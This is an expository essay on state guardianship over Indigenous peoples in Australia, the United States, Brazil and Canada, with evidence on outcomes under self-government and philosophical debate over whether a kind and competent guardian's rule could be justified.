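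These laws gave a Chief Protector or a board control over who entered and left the reserves, whom residents married and where they worked. The local protector was usually a police officer. In Queensland, officials also controlled many workers' wages and savings, and in 2019 the state agreed to pay 190 million Australian dollars to settle a lawsuit over the money. According to the Australian Human Rights Commission's timeline, Queensland's director of native welfare was the legal guardian of all Aboriginal children until 1965, even if their parents were alive.

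Officials in Queensland and Western Australia took children from their mothers at about the age of four, put them in dormitories and sent them out to work at about fourteen. If a girl became pregnant, they sent her back to have the baby, and later took that child too. One woman told an inquiry that in the 1930s her family had smeared the children with charcoal and animal fat every morning, so that police would not pick out the lighter-skinned ones from a distance.

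The inquiry concluded that officials had forcibly removed between one in ten and one in three Aboriginal children from about 1910 to 1970. The range is wide because many records are lost and others don't mention that a child was Aboriginal. Working from incomplete files, the historian Peter Read counted 5,625 removals in New South Wales alone between 1883 and 1969.

At first the officials aimed to shelter what they believed was a dying race. Then they noticed that the number of Aboriginal people with some European ancestry was growing. In 1937 A. O. Neville, the Chief Protector of Western Australia, told a newspaper that he expected those of full Aboriginal descent to be extinct in about a century and the rest to be absorbed into the white population. A conference of officials endorsed absorption that year. By the 1950s the official aim was for all Aboriginal people to live like other Australians,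 and officials removed more children from their families than before.

Governments spent very little on the people they controlled closely. In 1938–39 the Commonwealth spent £1 a year on each Aboriginal person in its care, compared with £42 10s on a non-Indigenous pensioner. Residents of the settlements were constantly hungry, went without medical treatment and often died young.

### The United States as trustee

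*Cherokee Nation v. State of Georgia* described Indigenous peoples as wards but gave them no way to enforce a guardian's duties. In 1838 American soldiers forced about 16,000 Cherokees to leave for land west of the Mississippi, and perhaps 4,000 died in the camps or on the way.

The Supreme Court later used the comparison to justify federal power over the tribes. In *United States v. Kagama* (1886), it had to decide whether Congress could apply federal criminal law on a reservation, although the Constitution did not clearly allow this. The justices reasoned that the tribes were weak and dependent, largely because of what the United States had done to them. They wrote that from this weakness "there arises the duty of protection, and with it the power".

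Congress used that power the next year to pass the Dawes Act, which broke up land that tribes held in common. The head of a family usually received 160 acres and a single adult 80. The government would hold each plot in trust for 25 years so that nobody could cheat the owner out of it. It could also buy the rest of a reservation and open it to settlers. Western settlers wanted the land and supported the law. Reformers who called themselves Friends of the Indian also supported it, because they thought private farms would make Indigenous people prosperous citizens and rescue them from corrupt agents.

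Indigenous landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy. Roughly two-thirds of the lost land went to outsiders as "surplus". Poor owners lost much of the rest after the trust on their plots ended, when they sold the land or could not pay the new taxes. A 1906 amendment let officials end a trust early if they judged the owner competent, and they sometimes did so against the owner's wishes.

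The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf tried to stop the sale of his people's reservation on the grounds that a treaty required three-quarters of the adult men to agree to it. In 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could break the treaty and that judges had to presume Congress had acted in good faith towards its wards.

The government collected income from grazing, timber and oil for the owners of land still in trust. In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a banker from the Blackfeet reservation in Montana, sued on behalf of about 300,000 account holders because the government could not say how much it owed them. Three years later a federal judge found that the government had breached its duty as trustee. He also held two cabinet secretaries in contempt for failing to hand over records. The Treasury had destroyed 162 boxes of documents during the case. The government settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion, including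 about $1.9 billion to buy back plots that inheritance had split among too many owners.

Much of this loss came from a century of poor record-keeping by clerks rather than from theft. Their superiors had little reason to correct the problem, because account holders could not take their money elsewhere.

### Brazil's Indian Protection Service

Cândido Rondon, an army officer who had laid telegraph lines through Brazil's interior, was the first director of the Indian Protection Service. He told his staff to die if necessary but never to kill, at a time when some Brazilians openly defended exterminating Indigenous peoples who got in the way of settlement. The Service was meant to protect Indigenous peoples, secure their land and gradually bring them into national life. Brazilian law deemed them incapable of managing many of their own affairs, so the Service acted for them. It could lease their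 land, sell their timber and cattle, and put them to work at its posts.

By the 1960s the agency had become a danger to the people it served. In 1967 the interior minister appointed a public prosecutor, Jader de Figueiredo Correia, to investigate. Figueiredo's team visited more than 130 posts and wrote a report of about 7,000 pages. They found that officials had stolen land and income, enslaved and sexually abused people, and tortured them, at some posts by crushing their ankles between two stakes. Figueiredo also investigated massacres by outsiders: in 1963 men working for a rubber company had killed about thirty Cinta Larga, and other people had handed out sugar laced with arsenic. Even so, Figueiredo thought withholding help was the most efficient way to murder people.

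Investigators accused 134 officials of more than a thousand crimes. The government dismissed 38 of the officials and jailed none. It then replaced the Service with Funai, which kept the same legal powers over Indigenous people. The report disappeared, and many people believed it had burned in a fire until a researcher found most of it in a Rio de Janeiro museum in 2012. A British newspaper article about the scandal had more effect, leading readers to found Survival International in 1969.

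### How much of the harm needed a bad guardian?

Cruelty and greed explain most of what Figueiredo found, as well as Jeanneret's pistols and many settlers' support for the Dawes Act. But some of the worst losses happened under people who wanted to help, including Robinson, the officers who built the Andaman Homes and many of the Friends of the Indian. Six mechanisms caused most of the harm, and none required the guardian to have bad intentions.

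| Mechanism | Where it is clearest | What happened under sincere guardians |
|---|---|---|
| The guardian had interests that competed with the wards' | Sale of "surplus" land in the United States | Reformers and land-hungry settlers backed the same law |
| Nobody outside reviewed the guardian | Brazil's posts before 1967 | American clerks lost track of money that nobody made them account for |
| Wards could not complain or leave | Flinders Island | Robinson's promises of safety turned into permanent exile |
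| Protection justified further control | Australian child removal | Officials saw families' resistance as a reason to separate them more completely |
| Guardians crowded people together or exposed them to disease | Flinders Island and the Andaman Homes | Rations and doctors did not stop the epidemics |
| The arrangement had no end date | Queensland, until 1965 | Each generation of officials found a new reason to continue |

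Officials with competing interests did not always feel a conflict between them. Australian officials sent Aboriginal girls out as domestic servants because white households wanted cheap help, and because they thought long hours would keep the girls chaste. An official could fully believe he was protecting the girls' chastity while the demand for cheap help kept the policy going. Good intentions might even have prolonged the policy, since officials who thought they were saving the girls had less reason to ask who profited from their work.

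The growth of control is easiest to follow in New South Wales. The protection board first relied on persuasion and threats, and people in one area got free railway tickets out if they left their daughters behind. Working with Indigenous Australians' *Bringing them home* describes how the board then lobbied for a law giving it custody of children, which it got in 1909. The law required a court to find that a child was neglected, but parliament removed that requirement in 1915. Officials also gave some children new names and sent them far away so that they could not find their way home. Each step made sense to someone who already believed the children were better off without their parents.

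Outside review helped only when the reviewer could act and did not share the guardian's assumptions. After 1940, New South Wales had to take removal cases to court under the ordinary child welfare law, and other states later followed. But judges tended to treat poverty as neglect, and until 1966 many Aboriginal families could not get the benefits that helped poor white families stay together. Removals fell only after 1972, when Aboriginal legal services began to represent families, and the drop was immediate. The petition of 1846 and Cobell's lawsuit also worked because wards, or people they had chosen, brought the complaint. Figueiredo, however, investigated at a minister's request, and Indigenous people could not follow up his findings when the government lost interest.

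### The Xingu park

The strongest case for guardianship, like the Figueiredo report, comes from Brazil in the 1960s. In 1961 the country's president created the Xingu park in Mato Grosso after a long campaign by the brothers Orlando, Cláudio and Leonardo Villas-Bôas and their allies. The park covers about 26,000 square kilometres, slightly less than Belgium. The brothers had arrived in the 1940s on a government expedition to open up the interior, and they were there during the measles epidemic of 1954. Orlando became the park's first director.

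The brothers kept out ranchers, prospectors and most missionaries. From 1965, doctors from a medical school in São Paulo vaccinated the residents and returned regularly to examine them. The peoples of the upper Xingu had fallen from perhaps 3,000 in the 1880s to well under a thousand by the 1950s. More than 6,000 people from sixteen peoples now live in the park, though part of the increase came from others moving in. Most still speak their own languages, and they have kept their villages, chiefs and ceremonies.

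The brothers had about as much power as Robinson. They decided which people and goods entered the park, and some critics thought they ran it as a showcase of unspoiled life for visiting dignitaries. They were also as sincere as Robinson, so sincerity can't explain why they did so much better. A more likely explanation is that most of the original residents stayed in scattered villages on their own land, where they could feed themselves. The brothers also had no use for the residents' labour and did not try to turn them into Brazilian peasants.

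The brothers' most disputed decisions resembled Robinson's. When outsiders overran a people elsewhere, the brothers tried to bring the survivors into the park. They persuaded most of the Kayabi to leave the Teles Pires river, where rubber tappers had moved in, though some refused. The Ikpeng came in 1967, and about forty surviving Tapayuna arrived around 1970. The Panará followed in 1975, two years after Funai had contacted them. The Panará had to live near old enemies and moved several times within the park, and in the 1990s many went back to the part of their land that ranchers and miners had not ruined. Bringing these four peoples into the park probably saved lives, because all of them were in serious danger, but it also made it easier for others to take the land.

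The park depended on the goodwill of whoever governed Brazil. In 1971 the military government built a highway through the park's northern end and removed the land beyond the road from the park, and the brothers could not stop it.

### What would have happened without a guardian?

Defenders of these policies can point out that the wards were already dying before they were removed. Most Aboriginal Tasmanians were dead before Robinson sent anyone to Flinders Island, and disease was killing people far from any government camp. In February 1830 Robinson found a woman's remains in southern Tasmania, and his guides told him illness had killed many others there. Anyone who stayed behind also risked being shot by settlers. Some of the exiles probably lived longer because they went with him.

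Stevens points out that many Aboriginal Tasmanians were never exiled to Wybalenna. Some worked for settlers or on whaling ships, and a number of women stayed with sealers on the Bass Strait islands. Many Aboriginal Tasmanians today are descended from those women. Sealers had kidnapped some of them and treated them brutally, so this was not a good alternative to exile. But the survival of people outside Wybalenna shows that the exiles' deaths can't be explained simply by saying that their people were doomed.

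The Andamans allow a closer comparison, since several peoples faced the same colony. The Jarawa fought it and stayed out of the Homes. They now outnumber the Great Andamanese several times over, although the Great Andamanese were once the much larger group. But the Jangil of Rutland Island also avoided the British, and they had died out by the 1920s, probably from disease. Avoiding the guardian improved a people's chances of survival but didn't guarantee it.

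In the United States, the Red Lake Ojibwe of Minnesota refused to let the government divide their remaining reservation into private plots, and they still hold it in common. Most of their neighbours accepted the division, or could not prevent it, and lost much of their land. Red Lake had already given up a lot of territory, and settlers may have wanted the remainder less than they wanted good farmland. Still, Red Lake's experience contradicts the prediction, made by reformers who supported the division, that a tribe would lose its land unless each family owned a plot.

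The governments that acted as guardians helped cause the harm they were supposed to prevent, so it is also misleading to compare a guardian only with no guardian. Arthur's government granted hunting grounds to sheep farmers while Robinson was promising the hunters a refuge. Congress opened the reservations to the settlers it was supposed to protect the tribes from. These governments could have limited what settlers took without controlling anyone's marriage, wages or children. In the Xingu, the most useful thing the brothers did for the original residents, apart from getting them vaccinated, was to keep other people off their land.

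Restraining settlers would have been expensive and unpopular, and a governor who tried might have failed. After the war, Arthur told the government in London that it had been a fatal mistake not to make a treaty with the Aboriginal Tasmanians when the British first arrived.

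## Did peoples fare better once they governed themselves?

The best evidence comes from the United States, where hundreds of tribes lived under the same guardian and took back control at different times and to different degrees.

### How American tribes took over federal programmes

Congress first tried to end wardship by dropping its own obligations. Under a policy called termination, begun in 1953, it withdrew federal protection, services and tax exemptions from more than a hundred tribes. One was the Menominee of Wisconsin, who owned a valuable forest and a sawmill. In 1951 they had won $8.5 million from the United States because federal officials had mismanaged the forest, and Congress took their wealth as a sign that they no longer needed a guardian. In 1961 their reservation became an ordinary county. They had to pay property taxes, their hospital closed, and their company sold lakeside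 plots to outsiders to raise money. Congress reversed the Menominee's termination in 1973.

In a message to Congress in July 1970, President Richard Nixon rejected both termination and paternalism. He argued that tribes should not lose federal money for rejecting federal control, and pointed out that Indigenous people ran only 2.4 per cent of the government's Indian health programmes. The Indian Self-Determination and Education Assistance Act of 1975 lets a tribe take over a federal programme that serves it, such as a clinic or a police force, along with the money. Officials have 90 days to accept or decline a proposal. Later laws added broader agreements called compacts, which give tribes more freedom to redesign the programmes they take over.

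Tribes now administer about 62 per cent of the federal Indian health budget, according to *Modernizing the Implementation of 638 Contracting at the Indian Health Service*, a memo by congressional staff (Degenfelder and Hulehan, 2025). More than two-thirds of recognised tribes have a health compact, but a tribe that prefers federal doctors can keep them.

### Incomes since the 1970s

The sociologist Stephen Cornell and the economist Joseph Kalt helped found the Harvard Project on American Indian Economic Development in the 1980s to find out why some reservations were prospering while others stayed poor. In *American Indian Self-Determination Through Self-Governance*, Kalt (2022) calls self-determination "the only policy that has ever worked" and credits it with remarkable growth across most reservations.

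Between the 1990 and 2000 censuses, income per head rose by about 36 per cent on reservations with casinos and 21 per cent on those without, compared with 11 per cent nationally. But reservation incomes had started very low, and Jonathan Taylor, who worked with Kalt on the comparison, told ICT, an Indigenous news outlet, that they were still less than half the national average.

A rise in income after 1975 doesn't show that self-government caused it. The Economic Policy Institute credits self-government, but it also attributes much of the rise to gambling revenue under a 1988 law. Tribes could open casinos because they were partly exempt from state law, so this money came from sovereignty. But a casino near a large city can make a tribe rich even if its council governs no better than federal officials did. Reservations without casinos are a better test. Incomes there also grew faster than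 in the country as a whole, though other things besides self-government changed in those years.

Cornell and Kalt (2010), in *American Indian Self-Determination*, present self-rule as a policy that works, but their research found large differences among self-governing tribes. In an earlier comparison of 67 tribes, unemployment was about five percentage points lower where the courts were independent of the tribal council. This may be because investors trust such courts more, but a council may also leave judges alone because the tribe is already stable.

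They also think a government works better when its form matches what its people regard as legitimate. In the 1930s the White Mountain Apache of Arizona and the Oglala of Pine Ridge, in South Dakota, both adopted constitutions on a federal model that concentrated power in a council and its chairman. The Apache were used to strong leaders and later built successful businesses. The Oglala had traditionally spread authority among several bodies, and Pine Ridge remained one of the poorest places in the country. This explanation is plausible, but the Apache also had more timber and a large city within driving distance, and we can't separate these causes by comparing only two tribes.

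### Who managed the forests better?

Forestry allows a narrower comparison, because tribes and the Bureau of Indian Affairs, the federal agency that ran most reservation programmes, did the same job. In *Bureaucrats and Indians*, Krepps and Caves (1992) found that timber operations tended to produce more per worker and get better prices on reservations where tribal employees did more of the forestry work.

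The economists saw this as a problem of incentives. A federal forester lost nothing by selling a tribe's logs too cheaply, and the tribe could not dismiss him, whereas a tribal forester worked for the people who lost money on such sales. The Menominee lawsuit fits this explanation.

But tribes decided for themselves whether to take over forestry. A tribe with good trees and experienced foresters had more reason to do so, and might have done well even under the bureau. This selection problem affects nearly every study of self-rule, because a community may have won self-government by already doing well. Timber output is also an incomplete measure of success, since a tribe in control of its forest may decide to cut less of it.

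### The votes of the 1930s

The best attempt to get around the selection problem uses votes that tribes held in the 1930s. The Indian Reorganization Act of 1934, whose drafters wanted to revive tribal government, ended the Dawes Act's division of reservations and let each tribe decide whether to organise under the new law. Tribes that accepted could get more federal help than tribes that refused, including loans and development programmes. But they also had less freedom, because officials supervised them more closely and treated many of their new councils as mere advisers.

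In *Indigenous Self-Governance and Development on American Indian Reservations*, Frye and Parker (2021) compared incomes on 84 reservations that had accepted the law and 29 that had refused it. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of their research, *Self-Governance Increased Long-Run Income Growth on American Indian Reservations* (2022), income per head by 2018 was 12 to 16 per cent higher for the tribes that had refused, after adjusting for incomes in the 1930s and other differences.

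The tribes that refused may still have been unusual, perhaps because they had abler leaders. Frye and Parker therefore looked separately at 41 reservations where the vote had been close. Tribes that narrowly refused should have been much like those that narrowly accepted at the start, since a few families could have changed the result. The income gap appeared in this group too.

Even in this group, the votes were not always very close. Frye and Parker report an average margin of about 11 percentage points where the tribe refused and 16 where it accepted. Among the close votes, the estimated income gap was about $2,060 a year, with a standard error of $650, so chance is unlikely to explain it. In the full sample the estimate was larger, at about $2,960, but the standard error was $2,160, so there may have been no gap. *The Indian Reorganization Act, Tribal Sovereignty, and Economic Development*,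 an earlier study by Frye, used close votes and the 1990 census to estimate that incomes were more than 40 per cent lower where tribes had accepted. Because the estimates vary this much between studies, the size of the effect is uncertain.

The timing of the income gap is more convincing. From the 1930s through the 1970s, the bureau's involvement in tribal projects was 42 per cent higher on reservations that had accepted the law. By the 1980s there was no difference. Most of the income gap opened before 1980, while supervision still differed, as one would expect if supervision was slowing growth.

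State courts, another outside power, may have helped the tribes that refused the 1934 law. In 1953 Congress put some reservations under these courts, using what Anderson and Parker, in *Lessons in Fiscal Federalism*, describe as the government's "guardian" power. In related work they found that incomes later grew faster on those reservations, possibly because lenders expected state courts to enforce contracts. About 62 per cent of the reservations that had refused the law came under state courts, compared with 31 per cent of those that had accepted it. Frye and Parker adjust for this difference, so it probably doesn't account for their result. Still, the faster income growth suggests that an outside court can help a people even where an outside manager holds it back.

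Freedom was also riskier. Incomes varied more among the tribes that had refused, and some did very badly. Federal supervision may have protected a handful of tribes from the worst outcomes while slowing growth for most of the others.

### Suicide and community control in British Columbia

Income is a poor measure of whether people find their lives worth living. The psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde approached that question by studying youth suicide among First Nations, the Indigenous peoples of Canada other than the Inuit and Métis. In British Columbia between 1987 and 1992, the suicide rate among First Nations people aged 15 to 24 was 108 per 100,000 a year, compared with 24 for everyone of that age in the province. Yet 111 of the province's 196 First Nations communities had no youth suicides in those years.

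In a 1998 paper, Chandler and Lalonde compared these communities on six signs that a people was maintaining or rebuilding its culture and its control over its own affairs. They thought young people who could see a future for their culture would find it easier to imagine one for themselves.

| What the community had | Youth suicides per 100,000 a year with it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-government | 18 | 121 |
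| A long-standing land claim | 87 | 147 |
| Most pupils in community-run schools | 71 | 116 |
| Some control of health care | 89 | 125 |
| A building for cultural activities | 99 | 129 |
| Control of police and fire services | 99 | 124 |

The rate was 137.5 in communities with none of the six and zero in those with all six. The zero is less striking than it looks, because most communities were small and more than half of all communities had no suicides. The rate of 18 for self-governing communities also rests on only two suicides in five years, among about 2,200 young people. At the other communities' rate, there would have been about 13. Chance alone probably doesn't explain that difference, but suicides come in clusters, so a single bad year in one community could have changed it greatly.

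Chandler and Lalonde repeated the study with deaths from 1993 to 2000 and found the same pattern. They also checked whether poverty could explain it, but the correlation between poverty and suicide (r = 0.11) was too small to distinguish from chance.

Selection is a much bigger problem here than chance. Every self-governing community had at least one of the other five signs, and all but two had four or five. All of the self-governing communities had spent years pursuing land claims. A community that can sustain a legal campaign for that long probably already has capable leaders and members who trust one another, and both might protect young people with or without self-government. The second study mostly covered the same communities, so it could not rule this out. Chandler and Lalonde acknowledged that some third factor might explain the link, and *The RISC research project*, a later paper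 on injuries in British Columbia, describes their finding as not causal.

Few others have tested it. When Oster, Grier and colleagues published *Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations* (2014), they knew of no earlier attempt to repeat the work elsewhere. They pointed out that several of the six signs seem to measure autonomy rather than culture. Their study of 31 communities found less diabetes where more people knew their traditional language, but it did not test self-government.

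Between 2001 and 2015, the suicide rate among First Nations people aged 10 to 19 in Queensland, Australia, was 26 per 100,000 a year in areas with low involvement in culture and community life, compared with 14 in other areas. Speaking an Indigenous language made no clear difference. These figures can't show whether self-government lowers suicide rates either, because First Nations communities in Queensland have so little of it.

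The White Mountain Apache provide a more direct example of how self-government might save lives. Their council used its own legal authority to require people on the reservation to report suicidal behaviour, so that health workers could follow up each case. *Trends in Adolescent Suicide by Method in the US, 1999-2020* credits the programme with reducing suicide attempts and deaths among adolescents between 2001 and 2014. An outside agency could have set up a similar register, but people might have been less willing to report their relatives to it.

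### Land or self-government?

Canadian agreements let researchers compare the same communities before and after they gained more control. *The Impact of Self-Government, Comprehensive Land Claims, and Opt-In Arrangements* (Pendakur and Pendakur, 2021) compares the change in incomes in communities that reached an agreement with the change in communities that did not. This controls for any advantage that stays constant over time, such as a good location, but not for the possibility that a community was already improving when it signed.

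Household incomes rose by more than C$10,000 on average after a comprehensive land claims agreement, which settles a people's rights over a large territory. Self-government agreements without a land settlement did not raise average incomes, but they reduced income inequality, lowering the Gini coefficient by between 2 and 3.5 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

This weakens the claim that self-rule alone makes people richer. Land settlements usually bring money and resource rights as well as authority, and a council without money or resource rights has little to invest. But a people may want self-government for other reasons. An evaluation by Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada, the responsible government department, found that people in self-governing communities took renewed pride in governments they elected and that answered to them.

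### When self-government went badly

Tribal leaders can abuse power too. In 1987 the Navajo Nation bought a ranch in Arizona for $33.4 million from a middleman who had just acquired it for $26.2 million. The Navajo chairman, Peter MacDonald, had secretly arranged to share the profit. Senate investigators exposed the deal in 1989, and tribal and federal courts later convicted him. The Navajo council removed him from power and divided the chairman's authority between a president and a speaker.

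The same investigators found fraud, corruption and mismanagement throughout the federal institutions that were supposed to serve tribes. The Senate Special Committee on Investigations' *Final Report and Legislative Recommendations* therefore recommended agreements that would "abolish federal paternalism but ensure full federal support", rather than a return to closer supervision.

Majorities can also mistreat minorities. In 2007 Cherokee voters changed their constitution to deny citizenship to about 2,800 descendants of people Cherokees had enslaved. The Cherokees had promised these families citizenship in an 1866 treaty, and in 2017 a federal judge ruled that the promise still held. The Cherokee government accepted the decision. Without an outside court, the excluded families would have had to persuade the voters who had just expelled them. But the judge only enforced a treaty the Cherokees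 had signed, and did not interfere in their other affairs.

Tribes also depend on outside money. Degenfelder and Hulehan describe a backlog of 1,351 applications for payments that tribes are entitled to when they use their own buildings for federal programmes. The health service also used competitive grants to distribute more than $59 million for problems such as addiction and suicide, so some tribes that needed the money got none. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the government must cover more of the overheads of tribally run health care. *Supreme Court delivers expensive victory for tribal health care* (Peters, 2024) reports that a leader of a tribal self-governance group expected the ruling to lead more tribes to take over clinics.

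This dependence gives tribes reason to worry about offers of more freedom. Gover, in *An Indian Trust for the Twenty-First Century*, writes that past policy changes have left tribes wary even of plans to return resources to their control. The Menominee's experience gives them grounds to suspect that the money will end when the supervision does.

### Would a better guardian have changed the results?

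Most of these studies compare self-rule with one guardian, the Bureau of Indian Affairs, and doing better than the Bureau is not a very demanding test. Its officials often knew less than tribes did about which projects would suit a reservation, and tribes had little power over officials who got it wrong. The Bureau was also part of the department that Elouise Cobell sued over its accounts.

A guardian that understood each forest as well as the people who lived in it, and had no interest in the timber, would avoid many of the bureau's mistakes. It might also provide the insurance that federal supervision seems to have given a few tribes, but without slowing down the rest. The studies can't rule this out, because none of them included such a guardian.

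Self-rule may have some benefits that a more competent guardian could not supply by making better decisions. If Cornell and Kalt are right, people cooperate more readily with a government they regard as their own, even if an outsider could design a more efficient one. Young people may also benefit from seeing their community run its own school, if Chandler and Lalonde are right. The evidence for both benefits is weaker than the evidence that the bureau managed things badly.

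The Hoover Institution's summary suggests that federal supervision should be available to tribes that want it. The 1975 Act already allows something similar for health care. Tribes have not taken over 38 per cent of the budget, and federally run hospitals and clinics still account for most of that share.

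## Can rule by a kind and competent guardian be justified?

An American tribe that lets federal doctors run its clinic can take it over later. Wards in the older sense had no such option, and defenders of wardship thought the wards were better off without it. Most of those guardians ruled badly, but that doesn't rule out a guardian who is kind, competent and entitled to rule.

### The case for guardianship

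Anyone who makes that claim needs four things to be true:

1. Conditions have changed so much that a population can no longer judge or defend its own interests.
2. The guardian can judge and defend them.
3. The guardian will use its power for the population's good.
4. The limits it sets are no heavier than they need to be, and they will end.

Suppose an official takes charge of the valley of 120 people before the road crew arrives. He says that the people there have never heard of measles or land titles, that he understands both, that he wants nothing from them, and that he will leave once they can deal with the loggers themselves. If all of this is true, he has a serious argument for ruling them.

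The Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria considered a version of this question in 1539, when he asked what right Spain had to rule in the Americas. In *The First Relectio*, he held that the inhabitants were of sound mind and had been the true owners of their land before the Spaniards came. Near the end he nevertheless raised the possibility that they were too unintelligent to run a proper state, since they supposedly had no adequate laws, no literature and no careful farming. In that case the Spanish crown might govern them for their own benefit, as it would govern children whose parents had all died. He wrote of this argument, "I dare not affirm it at all, nor do I entirely condemn it". He added that such rule must serve the Indians and not merely enrich the Spaniards, and thought the rulers risked their souls if it did not.

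Vitoria had never crossed the Atlantic. His evidence that the Indians were incapable of governing themselves came from people who had, many of whom profited from Spanish rule. It was also wrong, since the Aztecs and Incas had cities, courts and irrigated fields. Consent, which he proposed in the same lecture, was a better basis for Spanish rule. A people that knew how the Spaniards governed might freely choose the King of Spain as its sovereign by majority decision.

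John Stuart Mill was more confident. In *On Liberty* (1859) he argued that society may restrain adults only to prevent harm to others, but he made an exception for children and for "backward states of society". Walford's *On Liberty, Despotism and Suppression* quotes Mill calling despotism a legitimate way to govern "barbarians, provided the end be their improvement" and provided it actually improves them. The exception no longer applies once a people can improve through free and equal discussion. It covered the kind of rule practised by the East India Company, which governed much of India and had employed Mill for 35 years.

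After the First World War, the victors used the argument to divide up Germany's colonies and much of the Ottoman Empire. *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations* describes the inhabitants as "not yet able to stand by themselves" and their well-being as "a sacred trust of civilization". "Advanced nations" would govern them under mandates from the League. Mill's test had relied largely on the guardians' good character. The Covenant added oversight by requiring each guardian to send the League's Council an annual report, which a permanent commission examined.

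The guardians wrote these reports themselves, and the Council consisted of other governments. The governed had to send their petitions through the power they were complaining about. Former Ottoman communities were the only ones to whom Article 22 expressly promised that tutelage would end once they could stand alone. Their wishes were also supposed to weigh heavily in the choice of guardian. An American commission found in 1919 that most Syrians it heard from did not want France as their guardian, but France still received the mandate for Syria. The drafters set no end point for tutelage in Central Africa and the Pacific. South Africa took over South West Africa under a mandate and held it until the territory became independent as Namibia in 1990.

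### Can anyone assume that the guardian knows best?

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *On Democracy* (1998), accepts that children need guardians, and so do a few adults who can't look after themselves. But he wants an independent finding, through some kind of judicial process, before anyone overrides an adult's judgement, because the power is so easy to abuse. Nobody held a hearing before the League of Nations declared whole peoples incapable, and the governments that wanted the mandates helped to write the declaration.

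Not knowing about something is also different from being unable to judge it. An immigrant who can't read the local contracts needs an interpreter and a lawyer, not a guardian. The valley's people are in much the same position with land titles. Measles is a harder case, because they may have to act before anyone has had time to explain it. That could justify a doctor in acting quickly during an outbreak, but it would not justify running the valley's affairs for a generation.

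Dahl mainly objects to the claim that experts know how to rule. He agrees that we should often follow a doctor's advice, but the patient still decides whether to have the treatment. Public decisions mix facts with judgements about what matters and how much of one good thing to give up for another. In a lecture published as Dahl (1985), *Las armas nucleares*, he tested this on nuclear weapons, where the case for leaving decisions to experts looks unusually good. An expert can estimate how many people a missile would kill. But it is a moral question whether a country already destroyed should destroy its attacker's cities in return, and Dahl saw no reason to think that weapons specialists were better at answering it. He suspected that their training might even dull their moral sense.

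The same goes for the valley. A doctor may know that a planned contact would kill about twelve people, but she can't determine from medical knowledge whether the survivors' longer lives would be worth those deaths and the end of their isolation.

Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, replies, surely rightly, that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others. Dahl's conclusion, that no adults are so clearly superior that they should have complete and final authority, is a generalisation about the people we know, and a sufficiently superior guardian would be an exception to it. But somebody would have to recognise that guardian. A people that can pick out the best judge of its interests must already be a fairly good judge of them itself, and if the guardian picks itself, the people have only its own word that it is superior.

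### Can anyone assume that it will stay kind?

Dahl thinks that even wise and decent guardians would probably abuse their power within a few years or generations. He asks how the first guardians would be chosen, whether they would appoint their own successors, and how anyone would remove a bad one, and defenders of guardianship rarely have good answers to these questions.

A guardian can also neglect people without becoming corrupt. Dahl quotes Mill's 1861 remark about the British Parliament, which then had almost no working-class voters. Mill did not think its members meant to sacrifice workers to their own interests, but he asked whether any of them ever looked at a question, even for an instant, "with the eyes of a workingman". The remark applies equally to Mill's benevolent despot, who would have to see through the eyes of people he considered barbarians. The American foresters who sold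 tribes' timber too cheaply mostly failed in this way.

### Who decides when a people is ready?

Guardianship is easier to accept if it is temporary, but the guardian usually decides when its wards are ready to do without it. It has a conflict of interest, because leaving means giving up power and perhaps revenue, and admitting that it is no longer needed. India's officials face a small version of this conflict when they judge whether the Jarawa are "prepared" for contact.

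By 1960 many former colonies had joined the United Nations, and they rejected the argument that a territory had to be ready before it could become independent. In Resolution 1514, the UN General Assembly (1960) declared that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". The resolution passed by 89 votes to none, and Britain, France, Belgium and Portugal were among the nine countries that abstained.

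The word "pretext" leaves some room for a guardian who sincerely believes that its wards are not ready. But the Assembly also called for immediate steps to transfer all powers "without any conditions or reservations", which removes most of that room. The Assembly denied that a people's unpreparedness gave anyone else the right to go on ruling them, though it didn't deny that a people might be unprepared.

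The Congo shows how much harm can follow from that principle. When Belgium left in June of that year, the country had perhaps twenty or thirty university graduates. The army mutinied within days, Belgian troops returned, and the richest province broke away. A few more years of preparation might have saved lives, but Belgium had already had more than fifty years to train Congolese doctors, officers and officials, and it had kept nearly all of those jobs for Europeans. If independence must wait for readiness, a guardian that profits from its wards' dependence can prolong that dependence indefinitely by keeping them unready.

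Resolution 1514 helped Indigenous peoples inside independent states much less, because it also condemned any attempt to break up a country's territory. Governments that demanded freedom from Europe could therefore still treat forest peoples as their own wards.

### What if all four premises are true?

These objections don't rule out a guardian that really knows best, stays kind, and leaves on time. Some philosophers think such a guardian would still wrong the people it rules, though they disagree about why.

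Immanuel Kant objected to the purpose of a guardian's rule. In *Theory and Practice* (1793), he imagined a government that treated its subjects as a loving father treats young children, deciding for them how they ought to be happy. He called this "the greatest conceivable despotism". People disagree about what happiness is, so a law designed to make everyone happy forces some people to live by somebody else's idea of it. He thought the state should instead protect each person's freedom to seek happiness in their own way, as long as everyone else could do the same.

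This objection is narrower than it sounds. Kant allowed the head of state to coerce everyone else without being subject to coercion himself, and he thought subjects had to obey even laws that made them unhappy. He also denied the vote to women, servants and most labourers. A ruler whom nobody could remove would pass his test if he only protected people's rights. The objection therefore doesn't apply to an official who only guards the valley's borders, but it would apply if he also told people what to eat.

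For Philip Pettit, the leading contemporary defender of the republican view of freedom, the border guard may be a problem too. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, holds that one party dominates another if it can interfere more or less at will in the other's important choices, such as where to live or whom to associate with, even if it never does. His example is an employer who could fire people for their political opinions but lets them speak freely at election time, so that they speak only with the employer's permission. In an interview with Persuasion, he traced the idea to the Romans, whose standard example was a slave with a kindly master.

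Being content doesn't make a slave free either. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) borrows Isaiah Berlin's argument that if being free meant getting what you want, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Berlin concluded that freedom requires every door to be open, including the ones you don't intend to use. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut them. On this view, people under a kind guardian are not free even if it keeps every door open, because it could still shut them.

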